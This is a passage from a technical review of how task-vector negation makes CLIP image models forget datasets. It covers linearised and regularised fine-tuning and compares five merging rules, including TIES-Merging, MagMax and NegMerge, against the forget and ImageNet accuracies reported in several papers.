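*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a proof, without using the linear approximation, for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The edited weights are θ_pre + τ_keep − λτ_forget, so the model also receives a task vector for the task it should keep. Let r be the dot product of the two tasks' patterns, which ranges from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones.

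If the tasks are unrelated (r = 0), the proof shows that for every λ ≥ 0, the error on the forgotten task is large and the error on the retained task grows by at most a small constant times λ. If their patterns conflict (r < 0), subtraction works for a range of λ up to the order of 1/r². If they are aligned (r > 0), the proof doesn't guarantee that subtraction works for any positive λ.

The theorem better supports the claim that subtraction preserves performance on an unrelated task than the claim that it removes an existing ability. Its small transformer starts from random weights and can't perform the second task until somebody adds that task's vector, so λ = 0 already counts as successful forgetting. CLIP, however, can recognise cars before any fine-tuning.

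Li and colleagues also tested a pre-trained Vision Transformer on telling odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and their colour could serve as a clue. The forget and retain datasets differed only in how colour correlated with whether the digit was odd or even.

| Colour clue in the two datasets | Best λ | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only in the retain set | 0.6 | 50.3% | 95.0% |
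| Same in both | 0 | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Reversed | 1.0 | 5.0% | 94.2% |

When the two datasets shared the clue, no amount of subtraction improved the trade-off, so it was best to leave the second vector out. In the reversed case, the model scored 5% where guessing would give 50%. It was presumably still answering by colour, so this is a poor example of forgetting.

SUN397 and ImageNet seem to share features. Their overlapping classes explain little of why SUN397 is so hard to forget, but their features could overlap much more widely than their classes do. For example, noticing a stove and a refrigerator helps a model recognise a kitchen in SUN397, and the model also needs to recognise those objects for ImageNet.

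This explanation is an inference that the papers above do not test directly. It would gain support if the SUN397 vector disturbed ImageNet images more than the other vectors do, relative to its effect on its own dataset. SUN397 was the only one of the eight datasets on which linearised models did not have the highest accuracy after addition, which is suggestive. It is also possible, as Ilharco and colleagues guessed earlier, that fine-tuning improves accuracy on SUN397 too little.

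### Fine-tuning that protects the retain set

If interference comes from the product τ·∇f on retain images, training can penalise that product directly. Yoshida and colleagues do this by adding a multiple of ‖τ·∇f(x_retain)‖² to the loss during linearised fine-tuning. The penalty requires retain images but no labels. Its effect is clearest at λ = 1, before any tuning. On ViT-B/32, the regularised vector gave 11.8% forget accuracy and 62.5% ImageNet accuracy, compared with 10.9% and 44.7% for an ordinary vector. With λ tuned, the regularised vector lowered forget accuracy to 6.7%.

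Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, make it possible to fine-tune without the retain images. Averaged over those images, the penalty equals τᵀGτ, where G is a matrix that someone can compute once and share in place of the images. G has a row and a column for every weight in the model, which makes it far too large to store, so they approximate it with two small matrices per layer. Computing these matrices for all eight datasets took about four minutes, using 128 images from each. Training took roughly a third as long as with the penalty of Yoshida and colleagues.

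Other methods keep the ordinary network, so the edited model runs at normal speed. Jin and colleagues train only the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different image patches. They found that a model fine-tuned this way stays closer to its own linear approximation than one with all its weights trained, and that training took about 10 minutes, compared with 18 for ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change towards right angles with each other. They prove that this tends to reduce interference even when tasks share features, but the proof is statistical and again relies on the linear approximation, so it doesn't guarantee less interference for a particular pair of datasets. TaLoS, a method by Iurada and colleagues, trains only the weights to which the outputs are least sensitive across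 tasks.

| Fine-tuning method | Reported by | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Liu and colleagues | 25.1% / 63.9% | 20.3% / 66.4% | 18.1% / 74.4% |
| Ordinary, right-angle penalty | Liu and colleagues | 18.6% / 64.1% | 19.5% / 67.4% | 16.3% / 75.4% |
| Attention only | Liu and colleagues | 19.4% / 64.9% | 19.2% / 67.8% | 24.9% / 76.4% |
| Attention only, right-angle penalty | Liu and colleagues | 15.7% / 64.2% | 14.8% / 66.8% | 14.7% / 75.4% |
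| TaLoS | Porrello and colleagues | 11.0% / 60.7% | 10.6% / 66.1% | 10.7% / 73.6% |
| Linearised | Porrello and colleagues | 9.3% / 60.5% | 8.3% / 65.5% | 7.5% / 72.1% |
| Linearised, penalty on retain images | Yoshida and colleagues | 6.7% / 60.8% | 4.7% / 66.0% | 3.7% / 73.0% |
| Linearised, penalty from stored matrices | Porrello and colleagues | 3.4% / 62.4% | 3.4% / 66.4% | 3.5% / 72.6% |

Small differences between papers mean little here. For ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 alone, the reported forget accuracy ranges from 20.4% to 25.1%. Yoshida and colleagues also list the original ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 as 66.7%, while most other papers list about 63.4%. The 60.8% figure is less than 95% of 66.7%.

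Attention-only training appears to fail on the large model, leaving forget accuracy at 24.9%, but that model also kept 98.7% of its ImageNet accuracy. The search for λ probably reached its maximum of 1 while ImageNet accuracy was still well above the 95% threshold, so a larger λ might have made the model forget more.

An average accuracy of 3.4% is below chance, so it doesn't show more complete forgetting than chance accuracy would. But it does limit SUN397's accuracy to 27% at most, even if the other seven accuracies were all zero, compared with about 50% after ordinary negation. Training can therefore find a direction that separates SUN397 from ImageNet much better than the ordinary task vector does, despite whatever the two datasets share.

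However, both of the strongest methods penalize changes to ImageNet outputs when training the vector, then use ImageNet to measure what the model has kept. Even ordinary negation can pass the ImageNet test while seriously reducing accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the test could miss such losses more easily when the vector is trained to protect ImageNet. A fairer test would measure accuracy on datasets not used in the penalty.

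## How do the merging rules combine many task vectors into one?

Researchers can get a better task vector by merging the task vectors of several copies of CLIP (a model pool), all fine-tuned on the same forget set but with different settings. The runs usually change a given weight by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. A merging rule combines these changes into a single number for each weight.

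Kim and colleagues compared five rules. Uniform and greedy merging come from research on making fine-tuned models more accurate. TIES-Merging was designed to combine models trained on different tasks, and MagMax was designed to help one model learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Kim and colleagues designed the fifth rule, NegMerge, for unlearning.

### One forget set, many training runs

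If τ_k is the task vector of run k, a merging rule M combines n of these vectors, and negation then works as before:

θ_new = θ_pre − λ · M(τ_1, …, τ_n).

Kim and colleagues deliberately varied only the random distortions to the training images across the 30 runs in their main pool. In their other pools, they also varied the learning rate, the weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training) and label smoothing (which trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class).

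TIES-Merging and MagMax come from work on merging vectors from different tasks, such as Cars and traffic signs. If two such vectors change a weight in opposite directions, the tasks probably need different values for that weight. A model pool for Cars contains only Cars vectors, so opposite directions come from the training settings or from chance, such as the order of the images.

The other difference is that the merged vector will be subtracted. The four borrowed rules were meant to produce a vector or a model that is good at something, but here subtracting the vector should make the model worse only on the dataset it is meant to forget. The formulas for uniform merging, TIES-Merging, MagMax and NegMerge don't account for this. If every task vector changes sign, the merged vector changes sign too, so these rules give the same result whether the vector will be added or subtracted. Greedy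 merging, by contrast, tests models along the way, so its result depends on what the tests measure.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a model has four weights, A to D, and three runs on the same forget set change them as follows:

| Task vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_1 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| τ_2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| τ_3 | 6 | 1 | −4 | 3 |

All three runs raise A by a lot and D by a little. They disagree about the direction for B and C.

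### Uniform merging

Uniform merging takes the average:

τ_uniform = (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n) / n.

In the example this gives (5, 1, −1, 2). Because all the runs start from the same weights, averaging the task vectors is the same as averaging the fine-tuned models and then subtracting the original weights.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed this kind of averaging in *Model soups* to make fine-tuned models more accurate. They averaged the weights of all the fine-tuned versions of a model, instead of keeping only the most accurate one, and called the result a model soup. A soup is a single model of the usual size, while an ensemble runs all n versions and averages their outputs, which takes n times as much computation per image.

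One test of uniform merging used 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings. The merged model, an equal average of all 72, reached 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five test sets of harder or more unusual pictures, such as sketches, the merged model averaged 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model.

Such an average can work because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in one region of low error. In general, the midpoint between two good networks can be a bad one. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice and mapped the error on the plane through the original model and both fine-tuned ones. The error formed a basin, and the best point often lay between the two fine-tuned models. Averaging helped more when the directions of the two task vectors differed more, which happened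 when the runs used different seeds, learning rates or image distortions. A very high learning rate could carry a model out of the basin, and including that model could spoil the average.

These results only partly support averaging for unlearning, because subtraction moves CLIP to the opposite side of its original weights, outside the region between the fine-tuned models that Wortsman and colleagues studied. A simpler reason to expect averaging to help is that it preserves changes common to all the runs and partly cancels changes peculiar to one run. In the example, A keeps its typical size, while B and C shrink to 1 and −1 from individual changes as large as 3 and −4. Subtracting the uniform average therefore still changes both B and C.

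### Greedy merging

Greedy merging also takes an average, but leaves some models out. The original recipe of Wortsman and colleagues has four steps:

1. Sort the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out images, best first.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Average the next model with those already in the soup. Keep it if the held-out accuracy of the average does not fall, and otherwise discard it.
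4. Continue until every model has had one turn.

The held-out images were about 2% of ImageNet's training set. The procedure starts from the best single model and keeps only changes that don't lower accuracy on these images, so the result can't be less accurate on them than that model. It was also more accurate on the ImageNet test images, at 81.03% compared with 80.38% for the best single model. On the five unusual test sets it scored 50.75%, a little below the uniform average.

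Suppose the models in the example rank in the order 1, 2, 3. Greedy merging starts with τ_1 and tries the average of τ_1 and τ_2, which is (4.5, 1, 0.5, 1.5). If this lowers held-out accuracy, it discards τ_2. It then tries τ_1 with τ_3, and if accuracy doesn't fall, the result is (5.5, 0, −0.5, 2.5). The entry for B is zero only because −1 and 1 happen to cancel. The vectors alone don't show which ones greedy merging will keep, since that depends on the accuracy tests.

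The original criterion for greedy merging, held-out accuracy on the fine-tuning task, suits unlearning poorly because here it would be accuracy on the forget set, which does not measure the harm to ImageNet. Kim and colleagues therefore rank the models by their loss on the retain set and merge them to reduce that loss. This requires retain images during the merge itself, whereas the other four rules need them only to choose λ. For this reason, Kim and colleagues left greedy merging out of their separate experiments on ordinary classifiers, where they allowed each merging rule to use only the forget set.

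Their account of the ordering is inconsistent. The main text describes ranking by retain-set loss and merging in the direction that minimises it, which seems to be the original recipe with a new criterion. The notes to the results tables describe combining models "in descending order of losses", which would put the worst model first. Both descriptions could be right if the procedure starts from the worst model and accepts others that lower the loss, but that would reverse the original recipe's order. Only the experiment code can show which order they used.

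The order matters because the recipe never rejects the starting model. If that model has the lowest retain-set loss, the final average can't have a higher loss than it does. Starting with the worst model removes this guarantee, since that model stays in the average. In the example, if τ_2 had the highest retain-set loss and the recipe started with it, then accepted τ_1 and rejected τ_3, the result would be (4.5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), in which even the direction for C is different.

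The effect of merging order may be small in practice. When Wortsman and colleagues ran greedy merging in three random orders, ImageNet accuracy averaged 80.79% instead of 81.03%. But they measured accuracy, not forgetting, and a random order is less extreme than a reversed one.

A low retain-set loss also doesn't guarantee a good task vector. A copy of CLIP that learned almost nothing from the forget set would still do well on ImageNet, but its task vector would help little with forgetting. Searching for λ can compensate for a vector that is too short, but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

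### TIES-Merging

*TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) aims to combine models fine-tuned on different tasks into one model that can do all of them, without further training. It identifies two ways that plain averaging loses information. First, a weight may matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for the others. If the changes to it are 6, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is only 2, although the two small values are probably noise. Second, two tasks may need opposite changes to the same weight, and averaging them gives a change close to zero, which suits neither task.

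The name is short for "trim, elect sign and merge", after the three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector separately, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries. If the sum is positive, the elected sign is plus, and if it is negative, the elected sign is minus.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the trimmed entries that have the elected sign. Zeros don't count towards the average.

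In symbols, if τ̂_k is the k-th trimmed vector and p is a weight, then

γ^p = sgn(Σ_k τ̂_k^p), τ_TIES^p = (1/|A^p|) · Σ_{k∈A^p} τ̂_k^p,

where A^p is the set of vectors whose entry for p has the sign γ^p. Yadav and colleagues then add λτ_TIES to the original weights.

The trimming is based on an experiment with eleven tasks, in which keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector gave about the same accuracy as keeping all of it. The recommended settings for people without held-out data for tuning are 20% and λ = 1.

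The sign election, which Kim and colleagues describe as a vote, compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative changes, not the number of runs on each side. If three runs change a weight by 5, −1 and −1, the positive sign is chosen by 5 to 2, even though two of the runs lowered the weight, and the merged value is 5.

The example has only four weights, so here each vector keeps its largest half:

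| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_1 after trimming | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| τ_2 after trimming | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| τ_3 after trimming | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Merged | 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 |

TIES-Merging drops the change to D, even though all three runs increased it, because it was among the smaller changes in each run. It keeps the changes to B and C, which the runs moved in opposite directions, and takes each value from a single run. After trimming, the changes to C were almost balanced, with 3 in the positive direction and 4 in the negative, but the merged value is −4, as large as any change in the three runs.

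Most of this comes from trimming. Without it, the same rule would give (5, 2, −3, 2). Trimming works on one vector at a time, so it ignores whether a small change recurs in the others. This makes sense when the vectors come from different tasks, because a small change in the Cars vector may be noise that would dilute an important change in the MNIST vector. But if all the vectors come from Cars, a small change that recurs in every run is more likely to be something the runs learned from the data.

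This happens less often in a large pool than the example suggests. With 30 vectors, trimming removes a weight from the merged vector only if that weight falls below the cut in all 30. In the ViT-B/32 pools of Kim and colleagues, between 50.6% and 52.1% of the entries in the TIES-Merging vector were zero, compared with about 47.6% in the MagMax vector, which has a zero only where no run changed the weight. This suggests that trimming and election together removed only about 3% to 4.5% of all weights. A small change that recurs across runs therefore usually remains in the merged vector, but its value comes only from the runs where it was large enough to survive the trim.

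TIES-Merging does well at combining several tasks in one model, which is what it was made for. Yadav and colleagues used it to merge the task vectors for the eight vision datasets into a single ViT-B/32, which averaged 73.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a scaled sum of the task vectors. On ViT-L/14 the figures were 86.0% and 84.5%.

They also merged ten language models that other people had fine-tuned on the same task, which is closer to a model pool. The table gives accuracy or a similar score on three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

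| Merging rule | RTE | MRPC | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.9 | 78.2 | 56.3 |
| Scaled sum | 71.8 | 86.0 | 59.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 72.2 | 86.8 | 58.8 |

TIES-Merging beats the average by a wide margin on RTE and MRPC, but it scores less than one point above or below the scaled sum. The average and the scaled sum point in the same direction and differ only in length, so nearly all of TIES-Merging's advantage over the average seems to come from the length of its vector. In the unlearning experiments, the search for λ sets the length for every rule, so the comparison with the scaled sum is the relevant one. Even before anyone tried TIES-Merging for forgetting, there was little evidence that it finds a much better direction when all the vectors come from one task.

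*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) uses TIES-Merging differently, to remove sensitive content from a language model. It merges two models that have already been through unlearning, to balance one that forgot too much against one that forgot too little. The entry ranked second of 26 in the competition, but this is weak evidence about the CLIP method, which merges models that have learned the forget set and then subtracts the merged task vector.

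### MagMax

MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight, together with its sign:

τ_MagMax^p = τ_j^p, where j is the run with the largest |τ_k^p|.

In the example, this gives (6, 3, −4, 3). Each value comes from a single run, so nothing cancels or shrinks. For C, the result is the −4 from τ_3, and the opposing 3 from τ_1 has no effect.

Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues developed the rule in *MAGMAX* (2024) for continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and can't go back to the data from earlier ones. For example, they divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and trained CLIP on one group at a time. Learning a new group usually risks making the model worse at the previous ones. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) is also intended for continual learning.

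The reason for choosing the largest changes is similar to the reason for trimming in TIES-Merging. When Marczak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on all of CIFAR-100 and deleted parts of the task vector, keeping the largest 20% of the changes was enough to get close to the full vector's accuracy. It took more than 60% when they kept randomly chosen changes, and more than 90% when they kept the smallest.

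Their method combines choosing the largest change with sequential training. CLIP trains on the first group of classes, the resulting model trains on the second group, and so on. Each task vector is still measured from the original CLIP, so it includes all the changes made up to that point. Changes to a weight add up when successive groups push it in the same direction and partly cancel when they push it in opposite directions. Marczak and colleagues confirmed that weights that kept moving in the same direction tended to have larger total changes. They describe choosing the largest change as a proxy for choosing updates that are consistent across several tasks.

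In a model pool for unlearning, every run starts again from the original CLIP, so the changes don't accumulate in this way. A large change to a weight in one run may only reflect that run's particular settings. The rule Kim and colleagues call MagMax is therefore closer to a baseline that Marczak and colleagues call MaxAbs, which applies the same selection to independent runs.

In the original experiments, MagMax averaged 74.5% accuracy and MaxAbs 71.2% over 14 tests in which the classes of a dataset arrived in groups. Plain averaging of independent runs and a rule that took each weight from a randomly chosen run both reached 71.8%. In another test, Marczak and colleagues replaced the largest change with the second-largest, the third-largest and so on, after scaling the merged vectors to the same length. Accuracy fell as they used smaller changes from sequential runs, but with independent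 runs it varied by only about one percentage point between the largest and the eighth-largest. The size of a change seems to carry much less information when the runs are independent.

One result is more favourable to the independent version. When the eight vision datasets replaced the class groups, choosing the largest change reached 74.1%, compared with 67.5% for averaging and 77.1% for TIES-Merging. However, Marczak and colleagues had fixed λ in advance for each rule, so part of the gap may again be due to the length of the merged vectors. All of these tests also involved adding vectors from different classes or datasets, so they don't directly show how the rule behaves when someone subtracts a vector merged from a single forget set.

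### NegMerge

NegMerge averages the changes to a weight if every run moved it in the same direction, and otherwise leaves the weight alone:

τ_NegMerge^p = (1/n) · Σ_k τ_k^p if all τ_k^p have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, all three runs raise A and D, so the merged vector keeps their averages and sets B and C to zero, giving (5, 0, 0, 2). Subtracting this vector changes A and D but leaves B and C as they were in the original CLIP.

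The rule is uniform merging with a filter, so it is possible to split the uniform average into the part that NegMerge keeps and the part that it removes:

(5, 1, −1, 2) = (5, 0, 0, 2) + (0, 1, −1, 0).

Kim and colleagues chose this filter because every run trains on the forget set, so a change that has the same sign in all of them probably comes from that set. A change whose sign depends on the settings is more likely to be a by-product of those settings. They also argue that weights with conflicting signs are more closely related to the retain set, so changing them would damage knowledge the model should keep. They object to TIES-Merging on the same grounds, since it picks one sign when signs conflict and changes the weight anyway.

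However, the runs share their starting weights and most of the training procedure as well as the forget set. In the main pool, for instance, every run uses the same weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero regardless of the images, and this pull has the same sign in every run. Sign agreement can therefore also reflect effects of the training procedure, and a pool that varies more of the settings should filter out more of them.

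NegMerge decides which changes to keep by their signs and ignores their sizes. If three runs change a weight by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, NegMerge keeps the average, although a change this small will hardly matter. If they change it by 6, 5 and −0.01, NegMerge discards all three changes, although the negative one may be pure noise. TIES-Merging would discard the changes in the first case and keep the 6 and 5 in the second, provided the other changes in each vector are neither all tiny nor all huge.

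The filter gets stricter as more models are added to the pool. If two task vectors have opposite signs for a weight, the merged vector has a zero there, and adding more models can't change that. In Kim and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/32, the merged vectors were 77% to 82% zeros with five models, depending on the dataset, and 90% to 95% with thirty. TIES-Merging tends to produce fewer zeros as vectors are added, because each one gives a weight another chance to survive the trim.

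A single unusual run can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a fourth run in the example gives τ_4 = (−1, 4, −3, 2). The uniform average for A falls from 5 to 3.5. TIES-Merging still gives 5, because the trim removes the −1, and MagMax still gives 6. NegMerge now sets A to zero and loses the largest change the other three runs agreed on. Kim and colleagues advise building the pool from reasonable training settings, since badly trained models add noise. They also mention that the rule could require partial instead of unanimous agreement, but they kept the simpler version to avoid adding another setting to tune.

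Kim and colleagues also tried alternatives to averaging. After the same filter, one version takes the smallest of the agreeing changes and another takes the largest, which in the example gives (4, 0, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 0, 3). Across the eight datasets on ViT-B/32, both produced somewhat less forgetting than averaging, though taking the smallest change worked better on a few datasets. They suggest that averaging works best because it evens out extreme values from individual models.

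### What λ does to the differences

The merged vectors differ in length, and the MagMax vector is always at least as long as the uniform average. The greater length is not an advantage in itself, because researchers choose λ separately for each merged vector, and doubling every entry while halving λ gives the same edited model. So only the relative sizes of the entries matter, as long as the search doesn't run into its upper limit of λ = 1. The last column of the table therefore divides each vector by its own entry for A.

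| Merging rule | Merged vector (A, B, C, D) | Relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (5, 1, −1, 2) | 1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 |
| Greedy, keeping τ_1 and τ_3 | (5.5, 0, −0.5, 2.5) | 1, 0, −0.09, 0.45 |
| TIES-Merging, largest half | (5, 3, −4, 0) | 1, 0.6, −0.8, 0 |
| MagMax | (6, 3, −4, 3) | 1, 0.5, −0.67, 0.5 |
| NegMerge | (5, 0, 0, 2) | 1, 0, 0, 0.4 |

Suppose forgetting requires lowering A by 5. With NegMerge, this also lowers D by 2 and changes nothing else. With uniform merging, B and C each move by 1 as well. With TIES-Merging, B falls by 3 and C rises by 4, and with MagMax they move by 2.5 and about 3.3. If the changes to B and C contribute little to forgetting but do affect ImageNet, TIES-Merging and MagMax will reach the limit set by the 95% rule after moving A less. The actual CLIP results fit this expectation, since NegMerge produced the most forgetting on average, and TIES-Merging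 and MagMax both produced less than uniform merging.

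## Which merging rule forgets most at equal retained accuracy?

Kim and colleagues compared the five rules on three CLIP models, and NegMerge had the lowest average forget accuracy on each. Its lead over the runner-up was 1.7 percentage points on ViT-B/32, 1.4 on ViT-B/16 and 0.4 on ViT-L/14. These leads are small compared with the 27 to 48 points that negation removes in total. Only TIES-Merging and MagMax were clearly behind, by more than four points on every model.

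### The main comparison

Kim and colleagues built their main pool, which covers 30 distortion settings, for each combination of forget set and CLIP model, making 720 fine-tuned copies in total. All copies used the same learning rate (0.00001), batch size (128 images) and weight decay (0.1).

Each merging rule then combined the same 30 task vectors, and the 95% rule determined λ for each merged vector. "Single best" is the vector out of the 30 that worked best when negated alone, so it shows what a user could get from the same training runs without merging. Each cell gives average forget accuracy, then ImageNet accuracy.

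| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.13% / 63.33% | 55.49% / 68.32% | 65.19% / 75.54% |
| Single best | 23.63% / 60.60% | 20.64% / 64.04% | 19.17% / 72.09% |
| Uniform | 22.50% / 60.55% | 21.51% / 64.60% | 18.10% / 71.91% |
| Greedy | 23.31% / 60.75% | 21.34% / 64.54% | 17.71% / 71.99% |
| TIES-Merging | 26.21% / 61.08% | 23.78% / 64.72% | 22.70% / 72.41% |
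| MagMax | 25.24% / 60.95% | 24.45% / 64.78% | 21.71% / 72.55% |
| NegMerge | 20.76% / 60.36% | 19.24% / 64.54% | 17.32% / 72.08% |

Merging 30 vectors with TIES-Merging or MagMax did worse than using the single best one on all three models. Uniform and greedy merging beat the single best vector by 0.3 to 1.5 points on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, but did worse than it by 0.7 to 0.9 points on ViT-B/16. Using the retain set during the merge didn't help greedy merging much, and on ViT-B/32 greedy merging forgot less than uniform merging.

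The result on ViT-B/16 comes mostly from MNIST, where the single best vector left 8.9% accuracy and uniform merging left 13.9%. Part of that gap is below chance (10%). If every below-chance result were counted as chance, uniform merging would trail the single best vector by 0.5 points instead of 0.9, but the order of the six methods would stay the same on all three models.

### Two datasets produce most of the lead

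The next table shows how many points lower forget accuracy was with NegMerge than with the single best vector. A negative number means the single best vector gave the lower accuracy.

| Forget set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| DTD | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| EuroSAT | 2.5 | −2.2 | −3.7 |
| GTSRB | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | 0.7 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| RESISC45 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
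| SUN397 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| SVHN | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

RESISC45 and SUN397 account for about half of NegMerge's lead on ViT-B/32 and nearly all of it on ViT-B/16. On ViT-L/14, the single best vector does slightly better than NegMerge on the other six datasets combined.

All six minus signs are on EuroSAT, MNIST and SVHN, which have ten classes each. In those cases NegMerge left the model with between 6.8% and 10.9% accuracy, which is already about chance or below. On the five datasets with more classes, NegMerge beat the single best vector in all 15 combinations of dataset and model. This consistency is better evidence for NegMerge than the averages are, although some of the differences are tiny.

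NegMerge's advantage over the other merging rules is less consistent. On ViT-B/32 it had the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on every dataset except MNIST, where MagMax was 0.4 points lower. On ViT-B/16 it was lowest on four datasets (Cars, MNIST, RESISC45 and SUN397) and tied with uniform merging on EuroSAT. On ViT-L/14 it was lowest on only three, and the forget accuracies were as follows:

| Forget set | Single best | Uniform | Greedy | TIES-Merging | MagMax | NegMerge |
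|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 34.6% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 32.7% |
| DTD | 24.7% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 25.5% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| EuroSAT | 5.4% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GTSRB | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| MNIST | 10.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 10.7% | 10.9% |
| RESISC45 | 17.0% | 13.9% | 11.5% | 21.0% | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| SUN397 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 43.6% |
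| SVHN | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

On Cars, greedy merging and uniform merging, which is a plain average of the 30 vectors, both made the large model forget clearly more than NegMerge did, with ImageNet accuracy within half a point of NegMerge's.

Without SUN397, the ViT-L/14 averages would be 13.0% for greedy merging, 13.5% for uniform merging and 13.6% for NegMerge. NegMerge therefore ranks first on this model only because of SUN397. It would still lead on the two smaller models without that dataset.

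The SUN397 result is impressive because ordinary negation has the most trouble removing this dataset. NegMerge lowered accuracy on it by 8 points more than the single best vector did, with about the same ImageNet accuracy (72.1% and 71.9%). The model still picked the right scene from 397 options more than 40% of the time.

### What unused ImageNet accuracy is worth

The methods were not compared at exactly equal retained accuracy. The search raised λ in steps of 0.05, so it usually stopped slightly short of the accuracy limit. Each step changes the weights more when the merged vector is long, as MagMax's is, which may leave more of the allowed accuracy loss unused. TIES-Merging and MagMax kept 0.2 to 0.7 points more ImageNet accuracy than NegMerge, so they could have forgotten more with a slightly larger λ.

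Results from Park and Cho give a rough idea of how much more. When they raised λ from 1 to 1.5, which brought their models close to the 95% limit, forget accuracy fell by about 4.3 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy lost. Forget accuracy fell less per point lost when they applied task vectors from one model to another. There, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased forgetting from 23.0 to 35.2 points and the ImageNet loss from 1.7 to 6.7 points, or about 2.5 points of forgetting for each point lost.

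At these rates, TIES-Merging would have gained 1.8 to 3.1 points of forgetting on ViT-B/32 by giving up the ImageNet accuracy it left unused, but it trailed NegMerge there by 5.5 points. On the two larger models, the unused accuracy would explain less than half of the gap for either TIES-Merging or MagMax. Both rules would probably still have come last among the merging rules, but by a smaller margin.

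With TIES-Merging, ViT-L/14 kept 48.2% accuracy on Cars and 73.1% on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was more than a point higher than with uniform merging or NegMerge. Cars alone accounts for about half of the gap between TIES-Merging and the single best vector on this model, and a finer search for λ might have reduced that gap.

The same correction applies to NegMerge. Compared with the single best vector, it kept 0.2 points less ImageNet accuracy on ViT-B/32, 0.5 points more on ViT-B/16 and the same on ViT-L/14. At equal retained accuracy, its lead would therefore be slightly smaller than the table shows on ViT-B/32 and larger on ViT-B/16.

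NegMerge seems to compare less favorably with the original task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, which came from one fine-tuning run per dataset. On the three models, it forgot 3.2, 2.1 and 1.7 points more, but its ImageNet accuracy was 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 points lower. At the rates above, giving up that much ImageNet accuracy corresponds to roughly 1.4 to 2.3 points of extra forgetting on ViT-B/32 and 2 to 4 on the larger models.

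So on the two larger models, merging 30 vectors may have achieved no more than one ordinary fine-tuning run. This estimate is rough because the rates come from other CLIP-type models, and Park and Cho found that the forgetting gained per point of CIFAR-100 accuracy varied threefold between models. Some of the spare ImageNet accuracy in the original results also comes from MNIST on ViT-L/14, where accuracy was already far below chance and a larger λ could have added little forgetting. The training recipes differed too, so the comparison reflects the whole procedure more than the merging rule.

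### Linearised fine-tuning changes the result much more

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with linearised fine-tuning on the two smaller models. They did not have the computing resources to include ViT-L/14.

| Method, linearised | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single best | 8.88% / 60.16% | 6.92% / 64.62% |
| Uniform | 9.12% / 60.47% | 6.84% / 65.26% |
| Greedy | 8.73% / 60.27% | 6.80% / 64.72% |
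| TIES-Merging | 10.66% / 60.38% | 8.44% / 65.12% |
| MagMax | 11.33% / 60.67% | 8.65% / 65.17% |
| NegMerge | 8.03% / 60.58% | 6.60% / 65.40% |

NegMerge again ranked first, and TIES-Merging and MagMax ranked last. But NegMerge's lead over the single best vector shrank to 0.9 points on ViT-B/32 and 0.3 on ViT-B/16. Every method left less than 1% accuracy on EuroSAT, GTSRB, MNIST and SVHN, so almost all the differences between methods come from the other four datasets.

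SUN397 makes the most difference here too. On ViT-B/16, NegMerge lowered accuracy on it to 34.1%, while uniform merging, greedy merging and the single best vector left it at about 37%. On the other seven datasets, uniform and greedy merging had slightly lower average accuracy than NegMerge.

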